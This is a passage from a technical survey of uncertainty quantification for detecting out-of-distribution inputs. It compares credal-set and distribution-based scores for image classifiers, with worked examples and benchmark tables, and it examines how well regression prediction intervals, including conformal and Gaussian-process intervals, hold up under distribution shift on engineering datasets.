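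The raw-score intervals contain the scores of every ordinary network whose weights lie within the ranges. Contrary to the paper's claim, the probability intervals do not always contain such a network's softmax probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and both raw scores range independently from −1 to 1. Interval SoftMax gives each class an interval of about 0.27 to 0.73. But an ordinary network with scores of −1 and 1 lies within the ranges, and its softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.12. Bounds that cover all such networks would have to run from 0.12 to 0.88. CreINN intervals therefore indicate how much the prediction could vary, but the prediction can fall outside them.

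Training also only partly determines the interval widths. The loss depends on a single vector, the "intersection probability", which lies the same fraction of the way from the lower to the upper bound in every interval. For the pet photograph, the lower bounds sum to 0.60 and the widths to 0.80, so the fraction is 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 and the vector is (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). Intervals half as wide around the same midpoints give the same vector and so the same loss. Evidential networks trained with an ordinary loss have a similar weakness.

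An ensemble of CreINNs averages its members' lower bounds and their upper bounds separately instead of taking the most extreme values, so its intervals do not automatically widen as the ensemble grows.

### Shifting a trained model's outputs

Decalibration, a method by Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, needs neither an ensemble nor retraining. It adds a constant t to the raw score for class k on every training input and measures how far the likelihood falls. The likelihood has a single peak as t varies, so a simple search can find the lowest and highest values of t that keep the relative likelihood at or above α. The method then adds each value to a new input's raw score for class k, and the two resulting probabilities of class k are the ends of the interval.

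If the training data allow shifts between −0.5 and 0.5 for cat, a photograph with a cat probability of 0.60 gets an interval of about 0.48 to 0.71, and one with a probability of 0.99 gets 0.984 to 0.994. More training data would usually narrow these intervals, because the same shift would then change the likelihood by a larger factor.

The method is fast enough for large pretrained models such as CLIP, which relates images to text, and it has a clear likelihood interpretation. However, it covers only one simple kind of change to the model. Models that differ in other ways could fit the training data equally well but make very different predictions for a new input, so the true range of predictions over all plausible models can be much wider.

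The same shifts apply to every input, so the interval for cat depends only on the model's original cat probability. An outlier that the network confidently labels as a cat therefore gets the same narrow interval as a familiar photograph with the same probability. Any OOD score computed from these intervals is a function of the original probability vector, so it adds no information about whether the input is unfamiliar.

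### Counting evidence near the input

Löhr and colleagues (October 2026) argue that in earlier credal methods, the width depends on how the models were trained rather than on the test input. Their method measures how much training data lies near that input, using the network's embeddings, the internal vectors from which the last layer computes its raw scores.

Each training example gets a weight between 0 and 1 that falls as its embedding gets further from the new input's. The sum of the weights for examples with label k is the evidence eₖ for that class, and e is the total over all classes. The local estimate of the class probability is p̂ₖ = eₖ/e. The method treats the evidence as if it were a count of observed labels, which gives any candidate vector p the relative likelihood

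Λ(p) = Πₖ (pₖ/p̂ₖ)^eₖ.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p̂ ‖ p) = Σₖ p̂ₖ log(p̂ₖ/pₖ), measures how far p is from the local estimate. Taking logarithms gives log Λ(p) = −e · KL(p̂ ‖ p), so the condition Λ(p) ≥ α becomes

KL(p̂ ‖ p) ≤ log(1/α)/e.

The plausible vectors form a "ball" around the local estimate, and the ball's radius shrinks as the evidence grows. The earlier coin example uses the same calculation, with an evidence of 100 and a local estimate of 0.6.

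Suppose the local estimate for cat is 0.9 and α is 0.05, so ln(1/α) is about 3.00. The table shows how the interval changes with the evidence.

| Total evidence | Radius of the ball | Interval for cat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.811 to 0.958 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.545 to 0.998 |
| 2 | 1.498 | 0.134 to 1.000 |

With evidence of 100, every plausible probability vector makes cat the most likely class. With evidence of 2, the local estimate is still 0.9, but the data barely restrict the probability of cat. The interval is asymmetric because a few labels that are nearly all "cat" cannot rule out a probability very close to 1.

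In one test, the researchers corrupted microscope images of blood cells with increasing severity. The classifier's accuracy fell sharply, but the intervals from earlier credal methods widened only slightly. The local-evidence intervals widened much more.

The method responds to unfamiliar inputs because it compares them directly with the training data, and its errors come from the same comparison. A rare in-distribution input, such as the hairless cat among ordinary pet photographs, may have little training data nearby and trigger a false alarm. An outlier whose embedding is close to many training examples gets a narrow interval and may be missed. Löhr and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the embeddings, and they leave open whether it can offer formal guarantees.

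### Measuring the size of a set

A detector needs one number for each credal set. With two classes, the natural choice is the interval's length, u − l. With more classes, a developer can average the lengths, but the average may miss uncertainty about groups of classes. Suppose one model predicts (0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15) for four classes and another predicts (0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35). Each class has an interval of length 0.20, yet the probability of "class 1 or 2" ranges from 0.30 to 0.70.

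Maximum mean imprecision, which Chau and colleagues introduced, accounts for such groups. In the version they use for classification, it is the largest gap between upper and lower probability for any group of classes A:

MMI = max over A of [P̄(A) − P̲(A)].

The widest range is 0.40 in both the four-class example and the pet photograph, where it is the range for cat. K classes have 2^K possible groups, so checking every group becomes impractical as K grows. Chau and colleagues therefore provide an upper bound, 1 − Σₖ lₖ, that needs only one pass through the classes. The bound equals the exact value in both examples.

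The generalized Hartley measure extends an older idea, that a set of n possible outcomes has an uncertainty of log₂ n. It divides the total probability into masses m(A), each assigned to a group of classes without specifying how the classes in that group share it:

GH = Σ_A m(A) log₂|A|, with m(A) = Σ_{B⊆A} (−1)^{|A∖B|} P̲(B).

For the pet photograph, the masses of cat, dog and rabbit equal their lower bounds of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. The lower probability of "cat or dog" is 0.85, because the probability of rabbit is at most 0.15. Subtracting the separate masses of cat and dog, which total 0.55, leaves a mass of 0.30 for the pair. The same calculation gives 0.10 for "cat or rabbit" and zero for the remaining groups. Single classes have a weight of log₂ 1 = 0 and pairs have a weight of log₂ 2 = 1, so the measure is 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 bits.

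With two classes, generalized Hartley and maximum mean imprecision both equal the interval length. With more classes, generalized Hartley has the same scaling problem, because ten classes form 1,023 non-empty groups and a hundred form more than 10³⁰. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) considers it very difficult to apply beyond five or six classes. That limit seems cautious, since Chau and colleagues compare generalized Hartley with their measure on problems with up to ten classes.

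In *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026) instead measure uncertainty as half the largest distance between any two vectors in the set. One possible distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two vectors. With total variation, the largest distance equals the maximum mean imprecision. For the convex hull of an ensemble, only the members need comparing, so ten models require 45 comparisons regardless of the number of classes.

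The paper criticises measures that use only lower and upper probabilities, because different sets of class probabilities can have the same bounds. For the pet photograph, the convex hull of the three predictions is a line segment and the intervals define a two-dimensional region, but both sets have the same bounds for every group of classes. The total-variation version of the paper's own measure cannot distinguish them either, since it is half the maximum mean imprecision.

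### The problem with entropy difference

Many experiments use the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set:

H_diff = max_{p∈K} H(p) − min_{p∈K} H(p).

With two classes, entropy rises from 0 at a probability of 0 to its maximum of 1 bit at 0.5, so the interval from 0 to 0.5 has an entropy difference of 1 bit. The interval from 0 to 1 has the same difference, although it is twice as long. A detector using this score therefore cannot distinguish complete ignorance of a class's probability from knowledge that it is at most 0.5.

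The entropy difference can even rank intervals in the wrong order. The interval from 0 to 0.2 scores 0.72 bits, but the interval from 0.2 to 0.8, which is three times as long, scores only 0.28 bits. Hüllermeier and colleagues object to the measure's sensitivity to an interval's position. Moving an interval of fixed length towards 0 or 1 makes the predicted class more certain but increases the entropy difference.

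The measure's score can stay the same while ignorance grows, as with the two intervals that score 1 bit. Chau and colleagues list a different flaw, that the measure violates monotonicity, the requirement that a larger set should not score lower. But the measure meets this requirement when one set contains the other, because the larger set's maximum entropy is at least as high and its minimum at least as low, so the difference cannot fall.

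Hüllermeier and colleagues also partly defend entropy difference, on the grounds that it measures how uncertain the amount of randomness is rather than how uncertain the probability is. For both the interval from 0 to 0.5 and the interval from 0 to 1, the outcome could be anything from certain to as random as a fair coin toss, so 1 bit is the correct score for uncertainty about randomness. Outlier detection, however, requires a measure of how much the data restrict the prediction.

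The choice mattered when they trained random forests on nine two-class datasets and let the classifier abstain on its most uncertain inputs. Accuracy on the remaining inputs improved clearly less with entropy difference than with interval length. Chau and colleagues found something similar with more classes: maximum mean imprecision and its fast upper bound both did better than entropy difference. When a credal method performs poorly with entropy difference, the cause may therefore be the score rather than the credal sets.

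## Intervals and distributions compared on the same models

The same ensemble can supply both a second-order distribution and an interval for each class. If one form detects outliers better, the difference must come from the representation or the score computed from it, because the underlying models are the same.

### What the interval leaves out

All four ensembles in the table give class 1 probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

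| Probabilities for class 1 | Interval length | Mutual information (bits) | Label-wise variance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.21 | 0.128 | 0.16 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.256 | 0.32 |
| one member at 0.1, four at 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.205 | 0.16 |
| one member at 0.1, 99 at 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.008 |

Every score based on the interval is the same for all four ensembles. The distribution scores are twice as high for the second ensemble as for the first, because more of its members make extreme predictions. They are close to zero for the last ensemble, because each score is an average over members and 99 of the 100 agree.

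A developer can compute the interval from the distribution but not the reverse, so the interval contains no information about the input that the distribution lacks. If an interval score detects outliers better, it does so by ignoring the distribution's probability weights, which must have been unhelpful for that purpose.

### When a lone dissenter should count

In the 100-member ensemble, the average probability of class 1 is 0.892, and the one network that disagrees matters little for predicting the class. It matters more for outlier detection, because a detector should flag inputs for which the training data don't determine the prediction. Networks that fit those data about equally well can disagree on unfamiliar inputs, and one disagreeing network is enough to show that the data allow another answer.

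The disagreeing member may also be badly trained. If so, it will probably disagree with the others on many familiar inputs too, which a developer can check on held-out in-distribution data. Suppose it produces intervals of length 0.8 on 10% of familiar inputs, and the detector is allowed to flag at most 5% of them. The threshold must then be at least 0.8, so an outlier with an interval of that length is not flagged. If the member disagrees on only one familiar input in a thousand, the same interval is a strong reason to flag the input.

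Some evidence favours keeping predictions that differ from the rest. Credal ensembling can drop the predictions furthest from a representative one before it forms the set. When Löhr and colleagues used it as a baseline in October 2026, they kept every prediction because doing so had detected outliers best in earlier experiments.

Another approach is to train the members so that their disagreement is more informative. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that when members differ only in their random starting weights, their disagreement mainly reflects chance in training. In their method, CreDRO, each member learns from a different share of each batch, chosen by highest loss. With five members and the default setting, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. The 50% member is trained as if hard cases will be much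 more common in future. If only that member disagrees with the rest, the prediction may depend on future data having the same mix of easy and hard cases as the training data. The researchers report that CreDRO detects outliers better than an ordinary deep ensemble or earlier credal methods.

### Six scores on identical predictions

Wang and colleagues compared intervals and distributions most directly. They used deep ensembles of five networks, three ensemble variants that need fewer computing resources (batch, masked and packed) with four members each, and two Bayesian approximations (variational inference and dropout sampling) with ten predictions per input. They trained every kind of model ten times on each dataset. From each set of predictions, they computed three distribution scores and three interval scores.

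Models trained on CIFAR-10 had to distinguish CIFAR-10 test photographs from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Models trained on SeaShip, which has six classes of ship, had to detect ships from other datasets (SeaShip-O) and copies of the test images degraded by noise, frost, fog and similar corruptions (SeaShip-C). Because the corrupted images still belong to the training classes, SeaShip-C measures sensitivity to covariate shift. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all six kinds of model.

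| Score | Form | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | CIFAR-10 vs Fashion-MNIST | SeaShip vs SeaShip-O | SeaShip vs SeaShip-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Hartley | Interval | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.886 | 0.856 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Interval | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.877 | 0.846 |
| Entropy difference | Interval | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.851 |
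| Label-wise variance | Distribution | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.825 |

An interval score ranks first on all four tests, but the choice of score matters more than the choice between intervals and distributions. On SVHN, the best and worst interval scores differ by 0.05, as do the best and worst distribution scores. The best interval score beats the best distribution score by only 0.013 there, and by less on the other three tests. Comparing only mutual information with entropy difference would favour distributions on both ship tests and intervals on both CIFAR-10 tests.

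To check whether the differences were due to chance, the researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare every pair of scores for each kind of model. The test ranks the ten paired differences by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh the rest. They counted each significant win as +1 and each significant loss as −1. Each score was compared with five others on six kinds of model, so its total could range from −30 to 30. On SVHN, the totals were 30 for generalized Hartley, 18 for Wasserstein distance, 6 for maximum mean imprecision, −8 for entropy difference, −21 for label-wise variance and −25 for mutual information.

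Wang and colleagues suggest that generalized Hartley does well because it accounts for the structure of the whole set. For example, maximum mean imprecision is 1 if the set allows any split of probability between two classes and excludes the other eight, and it is still 1 if the set allows any split among all ten. Generalized Hartley rises from 1 bit in the first case to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, in the second. This could help detect outliers, which may cause disagreement about many classes, whereas an ambiguous but familiar photograph may cause disagreement about two similar ones.

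The researchers also swapped the roles of the datasets, training models on Fashion-MNIST and on SVHN. Generalized Hartley had the highest average AUROC in three of the four additional tests. In the fourth, Fashion-MNIST against CIFAR-10, entropy difference had the highest even though it often does badly elsewhere, with 0.931 compared to 0.917 for generalized Hartley.

The kind of model sometimes mattered more than the choice of score. On ships from other datasets, generalized Hartley had an AUROC of 0.940 with packed ensembles but 0.752 with variational inference, a difference that no change of score came close to making up.

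### Why avoiding errors is a different task

Wang and colleagues also tested selective prediction, in which a model makes no prediction for the inputs it is most uncertain about. They measured accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over all rejection rates. Besides CIFAR-10 and SeaShip, they used images of lymph-node tissue from the Camelyon17 dataset. They trained on images from three Dutch medical centres and tested on images from those centres and from two others with different scanners.

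Wasserstein distance did best in the statistical tests on all four test sets, and entropy difference and mutual information ranked last. The margins were tiny. On CIFAR-10, the averages ranged from 0.976 for entropy difference to 0.982 for Wasserstein distance, which beat generalized Hartley by about 0.0001. A significance test can detect a difference that small if it recurs in nearly every run, but few users would notice it.

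Wang and colleagues attribute the small margins to the shared model. All six scores apply to the same predictions, so two scores can reject different inputs and leave accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy was also high before any rejection, which left little room for improvement.

The four ensembles in the first table suggest why the order changes. If all members are equally plausible, class 1 is correct with probability 0.892 in the 100-member ensemble and 0.5 in each of the first two. To avoid errors, a model should reject the first two and keep the 100-member ensemble, but the interval is the same for all of them. The weights therefore help predict errors, even if they reduce the influence of a rare disagreeing member that could indicate an outlier.

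Mutual information does use the weights but ranked near the bottom, probably because it is sensitive to disagreement about small probabilities. It is much larger when two members give a class probabilities of 0 and 0.1 than when they give it 0.45 and 0.55, although in a two-class problem only the second pair disagree about which class is more likely. Entropy difference has the same weakness.

None of the six scores is ideal for selective prediction, because they all measure disagreement between members. If every member gives each of two classes probability 0.5, all six scores are zero and the model answers, although it will be wrong half the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) shows that it is best to reject inputs in order of their expected loss under the task's loss function. When the aim is accuracy, this expected loss is 1 minus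 the highest average class probability, and it includes aleatoric uncertainty.

The same paper finds that mutual information is the best epistemic score for outlier detection. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results because the two studies compared different scores. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier derived one score from each of three loss functions. Log loss gives mutual information, and the Brier score gives label-wise variance. Zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted class is correct, gives a score that is zero whenever all members predict the same class. Three members that give a class probabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 would score zero on this last measure, although their mutual information is 0.11 bits. Wang and colleagues also found mutual information ahead of label-wise variance in six of their eight outlier tests. The scores that beat it most consistently,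 Wasserstein distance and generalized Hartley, are not among the three that Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier derived.

### Where the comparison has not been made

With only four to ten predictions per input, the two forms differ less than they would in a large ensemble. If one of five predictions disagrees with the rest, the mutual information is still 0.36 bits, more than for the evenly spread ensemble in the first row of the table, compared with 0.025 bits if one of a hundred disagrees. Larger ensembles would show more clearly whether ignoring the weights helps, but adding members would itself widen the intervals.

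The study tested only intervals between the lowest and highest prediction. Its ranking of the scores may not hold for sets built from relative likelihood or from evidence near the input. It also left out Dirichlet models, because Wang and colleagues saw no general way to convert them to intervals. Every Dirichlet distribution puts some density on all probabilities between 0 and 1, so taking the lowest and highest values would give each class an interval from 0 to 1 regardless of the parameters. A developer could cut off the tails, but the resulting interval would depend on the chosen cutoff.

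All the experiments were on image classification with at most ten classes. Generalized Hartley, the best interval score, is impractical for a classifier with hundreds of classes.

### New credal predictors against ensembles

Two credal methods from 2026 use a single trained network, avoiding the extra computation of an ensemble. Experiments with them change the model or the available information as well as the representation, so a higher AUROC may not be due to the representation alone.

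Hofman, Löhr and colleagues tested decalibration, which shifts one network's raw scores, on CIFAR-10. Its best AUROC using entropy difference was 0.894 against SVHN and 0.868 against CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes. Min-max intervals from twenty networks reached 0.957 and 0.916. Both methods produce intervals, so this gap reflects the difference between one network and twenty. Training took about 36 minutes for decalibration and nearly six hours for an ensemble of ten.

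The results also depended heavily on α, the share of the best fit that a plausible model must retain. Against SVHN, AUROC fell from 0.885 at α = 0.95 to 0.744 at 0.8 and to 0.303, far worse than chance, at 0.4. With very wide intervals, nearly every input has an entropy difference close to the maximum, and outliers need not score higher than in-distribution inputs.

The same method can give very different results in different experiments. For a deep ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, with min-max intervals and entropy difference, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.943 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, while Wang and colleagues report 0.795. The two groups used the same basic architecture but different optimisers, training lengths and image sizes. The difference of 0.15 is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the six scores on the same test in the controlled comparison.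 A new method's AUROC is therefore weak evidence about its representation unless the baseline uses networks trained in the same way.

Löhr and colleagues compared seven credal predictors, including their own, which measures local evidence, under a common training set-up. They scored each credal set by entropy difference and then by average interval length.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Networks | CIFAR-100, entropy difference | CIFAR-100, interval length | SVHN, entropy difference | SVHN, interval length |
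|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local evidence | 1 | 0.931 | 0.926 | 0.980 | 0.976 |
| Min-max intervals | 10 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.971 | 0.955 |
| Convex hull (credal ensembling) | 10 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.970 | 0.955 |
| CreDRO | 10 | 0.918 | 0.911 | 0.972 | 0.960 |
| Relative likelihood | 10 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.969 | 0.960 |
| Credal Bayesian networks | 10 | 0.867 | 0.872 | 0.892 | 0.907 |
| Decalibration | 1 | 0.859 | 0.879 | 0.911 | 0.942 |

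The convex hull and the min-max intervals have the same bounds for each class, so they give identical results when uncertainty is measured by interval length. With entropy difference, the extra vectors that the intervals allow change the result by only about 0.001. CreDRO's training method gave almost the same results here as ordinary min-max intervals, which casts doubt on how far the improvement reported by Wang, Faza and colleagues carries over to other set-ups.

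Switching the score to interval length lowered the results of the ordinary ensembles but raised decalibration's AUROC against SVHN from 0.911 to 0.942. Entropy difference works poorly for decalibration because entropy changes little around a probability of 0.5. With two classes and shifts between −0.5 and 0.5, an input with a predicted probability of 0.5 gets an interval of 0.38 to 0.62 but an entropy difference of only 0.04 bits. An input at 0.9 gets a shorter interval, 0.85 to 0.94, but a larger entropy difference, 0.28 bits.

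Local evidence had the highest AUROC with either score. Its lead was much larger for networks trained on BloodMNIST, a set of microscope images of blood cells. With breast ultrasound images as the out-of-distribution data, its AUROC was 0.983, while min-max intervals from ten networks reached 0.025 and no other baseline exceeded 0.1. An AUROC of 0.025 means that the ensemble was more uncertain about the blood cells than about the ultrasound images in nearly every pair. Löhr and colleagues repeated only the CIFAR-10 tests with interval length, so part of the failure on medical images could be due to using entropy difference as the score.

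The advantage of local evidence may come from its use of the training embeddings rather than from credal sets. Löhr and colleagues point to its direct comparison with the training data when they discuss the objection that uncertainty about labels is the wrong signal for outliers. A fair test of the credal sets would compare local evidence with another score based on the same embeddings.

Hofman, Löhr and colleagues tested such a score, but not alongside local evidence. They fitted a normal distribution to the training embeddings of each class and treated inputs in low-density regions as outliers. On CIFAR-10, this detector had an AUROC of 0.973 against SVHN with one network and no credal set, compared with 0.957 for min-max intervals from twenty networks. Against CIFAR-100, it had 0.873, compared with 0.916 for the intervals. The embeddings alone could therefore explain much of local evidence's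 lead on SVHN, but local evidence's 0.931 on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain that way.

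## Prediction intervals for numerical outcomes under distribution shift

Many models predict a number rather than a class, such as the strength of a concrete mix or the remaining life of an engine. They usually report uncertainty as a prediction interval, a range for the outcome itself. If the interval widens on unfamiliar inputs, its width can serve as an OOD score. A wider interval can warn the user and still miss the true value, because the prediction error may have grown even more than the width. The interval may also stay narrow and miss the true value, which gives the user no warning.

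### Intervals from a predicted distribution

Some methods predict a distribution for the outcome and derive the interval from it. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ. The methods differ in how σ changes for unfamiliar inputs.

A Gaussian process starts from a prior over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies how closely the function's values at two inputs go together. After training, the variance for a new input x is

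σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹kₓ + s²,

where K contains the kernel values between training inputs, kₓ contains those between x and the training inputs, and s² is the noise variance. The training outcomes do not appear in this formula. For a fixed kernel, the width therefore depends only on where x lies relative to the training inputs.

The interval widens away from the data at a rate that depends on the kernel. Suppose there is one training point, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.01, and the kernel is the common choice exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length-scale. With ℓ = 1, the interval's half-width is 0.28 at the training point, 1.58 at distance 1 and 1.97 far away, where only the prior matters. With ℓ = 3, the half-width at distance 1 is 0.69.

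In a deep ensemble for regression, each of the M networks predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ². Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, give the usual way to combine them:

σ̂² = (1/M) Σₘ [(μₘ − μ̂)² + σₘ²],

where μ̂ is the average of the means. If two networks predict 40 and 44, each with a standard deviation of 2, the combined variance is 4 + 4 = 8 and the 95% interval is 42 ± 5.5. If both predict 42, it is 42 ± 3.9. Networks with the standard ReLU activation extrapolate in straight lines, so the interval widens on an outlier only if those lines happen to diverge.

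### Quantile regression and split conformal prediction

Quantile regression predicts the ends of the interval directly. For a 90% interval, one model estimates the 5% quantile of the outcome and another the 95% quantile. The pinball loss makes this possible by penalising errors unequally. For the 95% quantile, a prediction that is too low by 1 adds 0.95 to the loss, and one that is too high by 1 adds 0.05. The average loss is lowest when 5% of outcomes lie above the prediction. The interval's width follows the scatter of the outcomes in the training data, and the loss does not constrain the width where there are no training data.

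Split conformal prediction takes any trained model and measures its errors on a calibration set. With m calibration errors and a target coverage of 1 − α, it finds the ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error, q, and outputs the prediction plus or minus q.

Suppose a model of concrete strength has errors of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5, 4, 5 and 7 megapascals (MPa) on nine calibration specimens. For 80% coverage, q is the eighth smallest error, 5 MPa. If a new specimen is exchangeable with these nine, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. This guarantee holds for any model and any distribution, as long as the specimens are exchangeable.

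Suppose all nine specimens were at most 28 days old and the new one is a year old. If the model predicts 40 MPa, the interval is 35 to 45 MPa, the same as for a young specimen with that prediction. Concrete hardens with age, so the true strength might be 55 MPa. Every interval is 10 MPa long, so using length as an OOD score gives every input the same score and an AUROC of exactly 0.5, with ties counted as half.

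*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) combines conformal prediction with quantile regression to produce intervals of varying width. The method measures how far each calibration outcome falls outside the predicted quantiles, then moves both ends of every interval by a quantile of those distances. On simulated data with uneven noise, the average interval length fell from 2.91 to 1.99 with nearly the same coverage. The coverage guarantee still requires exchangeability, and the variation in width still comes from the quantile model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that conformal intervals in general do not control how a model extrapolates beyond its calibration data.

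### Width and coverage can change independently

A simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) shows that coverage can change while the interval width stays constant. The noise grows with the input x, and the 500 calibration inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the test inputs shift towards small x, the half-width stays at 2.51 while coverage rises from 0.900 to 0.946. A shift towards large x would lower coverage without changing the width.

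Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, tested split conformal intervals using real data on the noise that aircraft wing sections produce. When they resampled the test set to favour certain frequencies and flow conditions, the average coverage of the 90% intervals fell from 90.2% to 82.2%, and the intervals did not get wider.

Intervals of varying width can fail in the same way. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov and colleagues, 2026) applied conformalized quantile regression to the tensile strength of steel, with a target coverage of 90%. On a random split, the intervals averaged 378 MPa and covered 91.0% of outcomes. Holding out entire data sources increased the average width by only 9%, to 412 MPa, but reduced coverage to 37.6%. On unfamiliar steel grades, coverage fell to 83.1%, yet the intervals averaged 357 MPa, slightly narrower than on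 the random split.

A prediction interval can still cover the outcome when the input is an outlier, because coverage depends on the size of the prediction error. Unfamiliar inputs often increase that error, but not always. Volkov and colleagues give the example of a predictor that is wrong by exactly 1 on every input, for which an interval of plus or minus 1 covers the outcome however far the inputs shift.

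### Twelve methods on seven engineering datasets

The most detailed comparison is by Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*. They trained 12 methods to produce 95% intervals and tested each under three conditions:

- **In distribution:** a random split of the source data.
- **Soft shift:** the source and target overlap but differ in their mix. On most datasets, a row one standard deviation above the mean of a chosen variable had an 18% chance of entering the source data, and a row one standard deviation below had an 82% chance.
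- **Hard shift:** the target is a regime with little or no representation in the source.

On five datasets, hard shift required extrapolation. Models trained on concrete up to 28 days old had to predict the strength of older specimens, and models trained on a power plant's cooler hours had to predict its output in the hottest quarter. The other three tested models on buildings with more glazing, faster yachts and faster ships than in training. On the remaining two datasets, the training and test inputs overlapped, but their relation to the outcome changed. In one, a jet engine had a new type of fault, and in the other, an air-quality sensor went from autumn into winter.

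The table shows average coverage for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. Width is a share of the full range of outcomes.

| Method | Coverage, in distribution | Coverage, soft shift | Coverage, hard shift | Width, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
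| Dropout sampling | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Bayesian network (variational) | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Quantile network | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted quantile trees | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Boosted trees with a normal distribution | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Split conformal (boosted trees) | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
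| Conformalized quantile regression (boosted trees) | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

In distribution, the conformal methods covered at least 0.946 of outcomes on every dataset, as the theory predicts. This result depended on correct data splitting: the engine dataset has many rows per engine, and Lawal and colleagues kept all rows from each engine together. When they split by row instead, conformal coverage on new engines fell by about 2 to 6 percentage points, even without distribution shift, and the intervals became narrower. The calibration errors were too small because the model had already trained on other rows from the same engines.

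Under soft shift, coverage fell modestly on average, but the loss was uneven across subgroups. The deep ensemble's intervals covered 91% of outcomes overall and 81% in its worst subgroup. On three datasets, the subgroups were ranges of the shift variable, and coverage was lowest in the range furthest from the source data.

Under hard shift, average coverage fell to between 0.40 and 0.75. The kind of shift mattered more than the method. The 11 methods averaged 0.46 on the five extrapolation datasets and 0.81 on the two where the relation between inputs and outcome changed. A statistical test showed no consistent ranking of the methods, though with seven datasets it could have detected only large differences.

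### Three ways the intervals failed

A decision tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its last split, so tree-based predictions and intervals stop changing at the edge of the training data. For buildings, the quantile forest and conformalized quantile regression both predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m² at 40% glazing, the value they had learned at 25%, but the observed average was 25.4. Coverage was between 0.02 and 0.04 for all the tree-based methods, including the conformal ones. Conformal calibration could not help because it adjusts the interval by an amount learned where the predictions were accurate. Since the interval width is also constant beyond the last split, it does not indicate how far outside the training range an input lies.

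Gaussian processes had the highest coverage under hard shift because their intervals were the widest. On the ship dataset, the default kernel covered every outcome with intervals twice as wide as the full range of outcomes. Such an interval does not help predict the outcome, but its width is a clear warning. When Lawal and colleagues chose the kernel by its performance on source data, coverage fell to 0.80 on the ship dataset and rose from 0.08 to 0.48 on the building dataset. Source data were not enough to identify which kernel would widen the intervals by the right amount on shifted data.

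The Gaussian process intervals also had low coverage when the new inputs were similar to earlier ones. For each feature in the air-quality dataset, at most 1.6% of winter inputs lay outside the earlier range, but the two Gaussian process methods had the lowest coverage, 0.71 to 0.72. The variance formula depends on the position of the inputs, so it does not respond to a change in how the outcome depends on them.

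Deep ensembles tended to give wider intervals to predictions with larger errors, but the intervals were too narrow. Under hard shift, the median rank correlation between width and error, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.65 for the ensemble, 0.22 to 0.23 for the tree-based quantile methods, and about zero for split conformal prediction. Intervals can be too narrow even when the ranking is perfect. Suppose the errors on three inputs are 5, 10 and 20, and the half-widths are 4, 6 and 9. All three intervals miss, but multiplying their widths by 2.3 would cover every outcome.

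The ensemble's interval width can therefore be informative even though its coverage was only 0.60. However, the correlation compares only shifted inputs, so it does not show how well width separates shifted inputs from in-distribution ones. The study also did not test whether a correction factor learned on source data would restore coverage under shift.

### Intervals designed to widen

Some methods try to make the interval itself widen on out-of-distribution inputs. *PI3NN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains one network for the prediction and two for the distances from it to the interval's ends. The two distance networks start with a large constant in the output layer, so the intervals begin wide. Training then narrows them where there are data, and the starting width should partly remain elsewhere. The relative-likelihood ensembles for classification use a similar idea. Training uses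 no outlier data, so how much wider the interval becomes on an outlier depends on the starting constant and the network.

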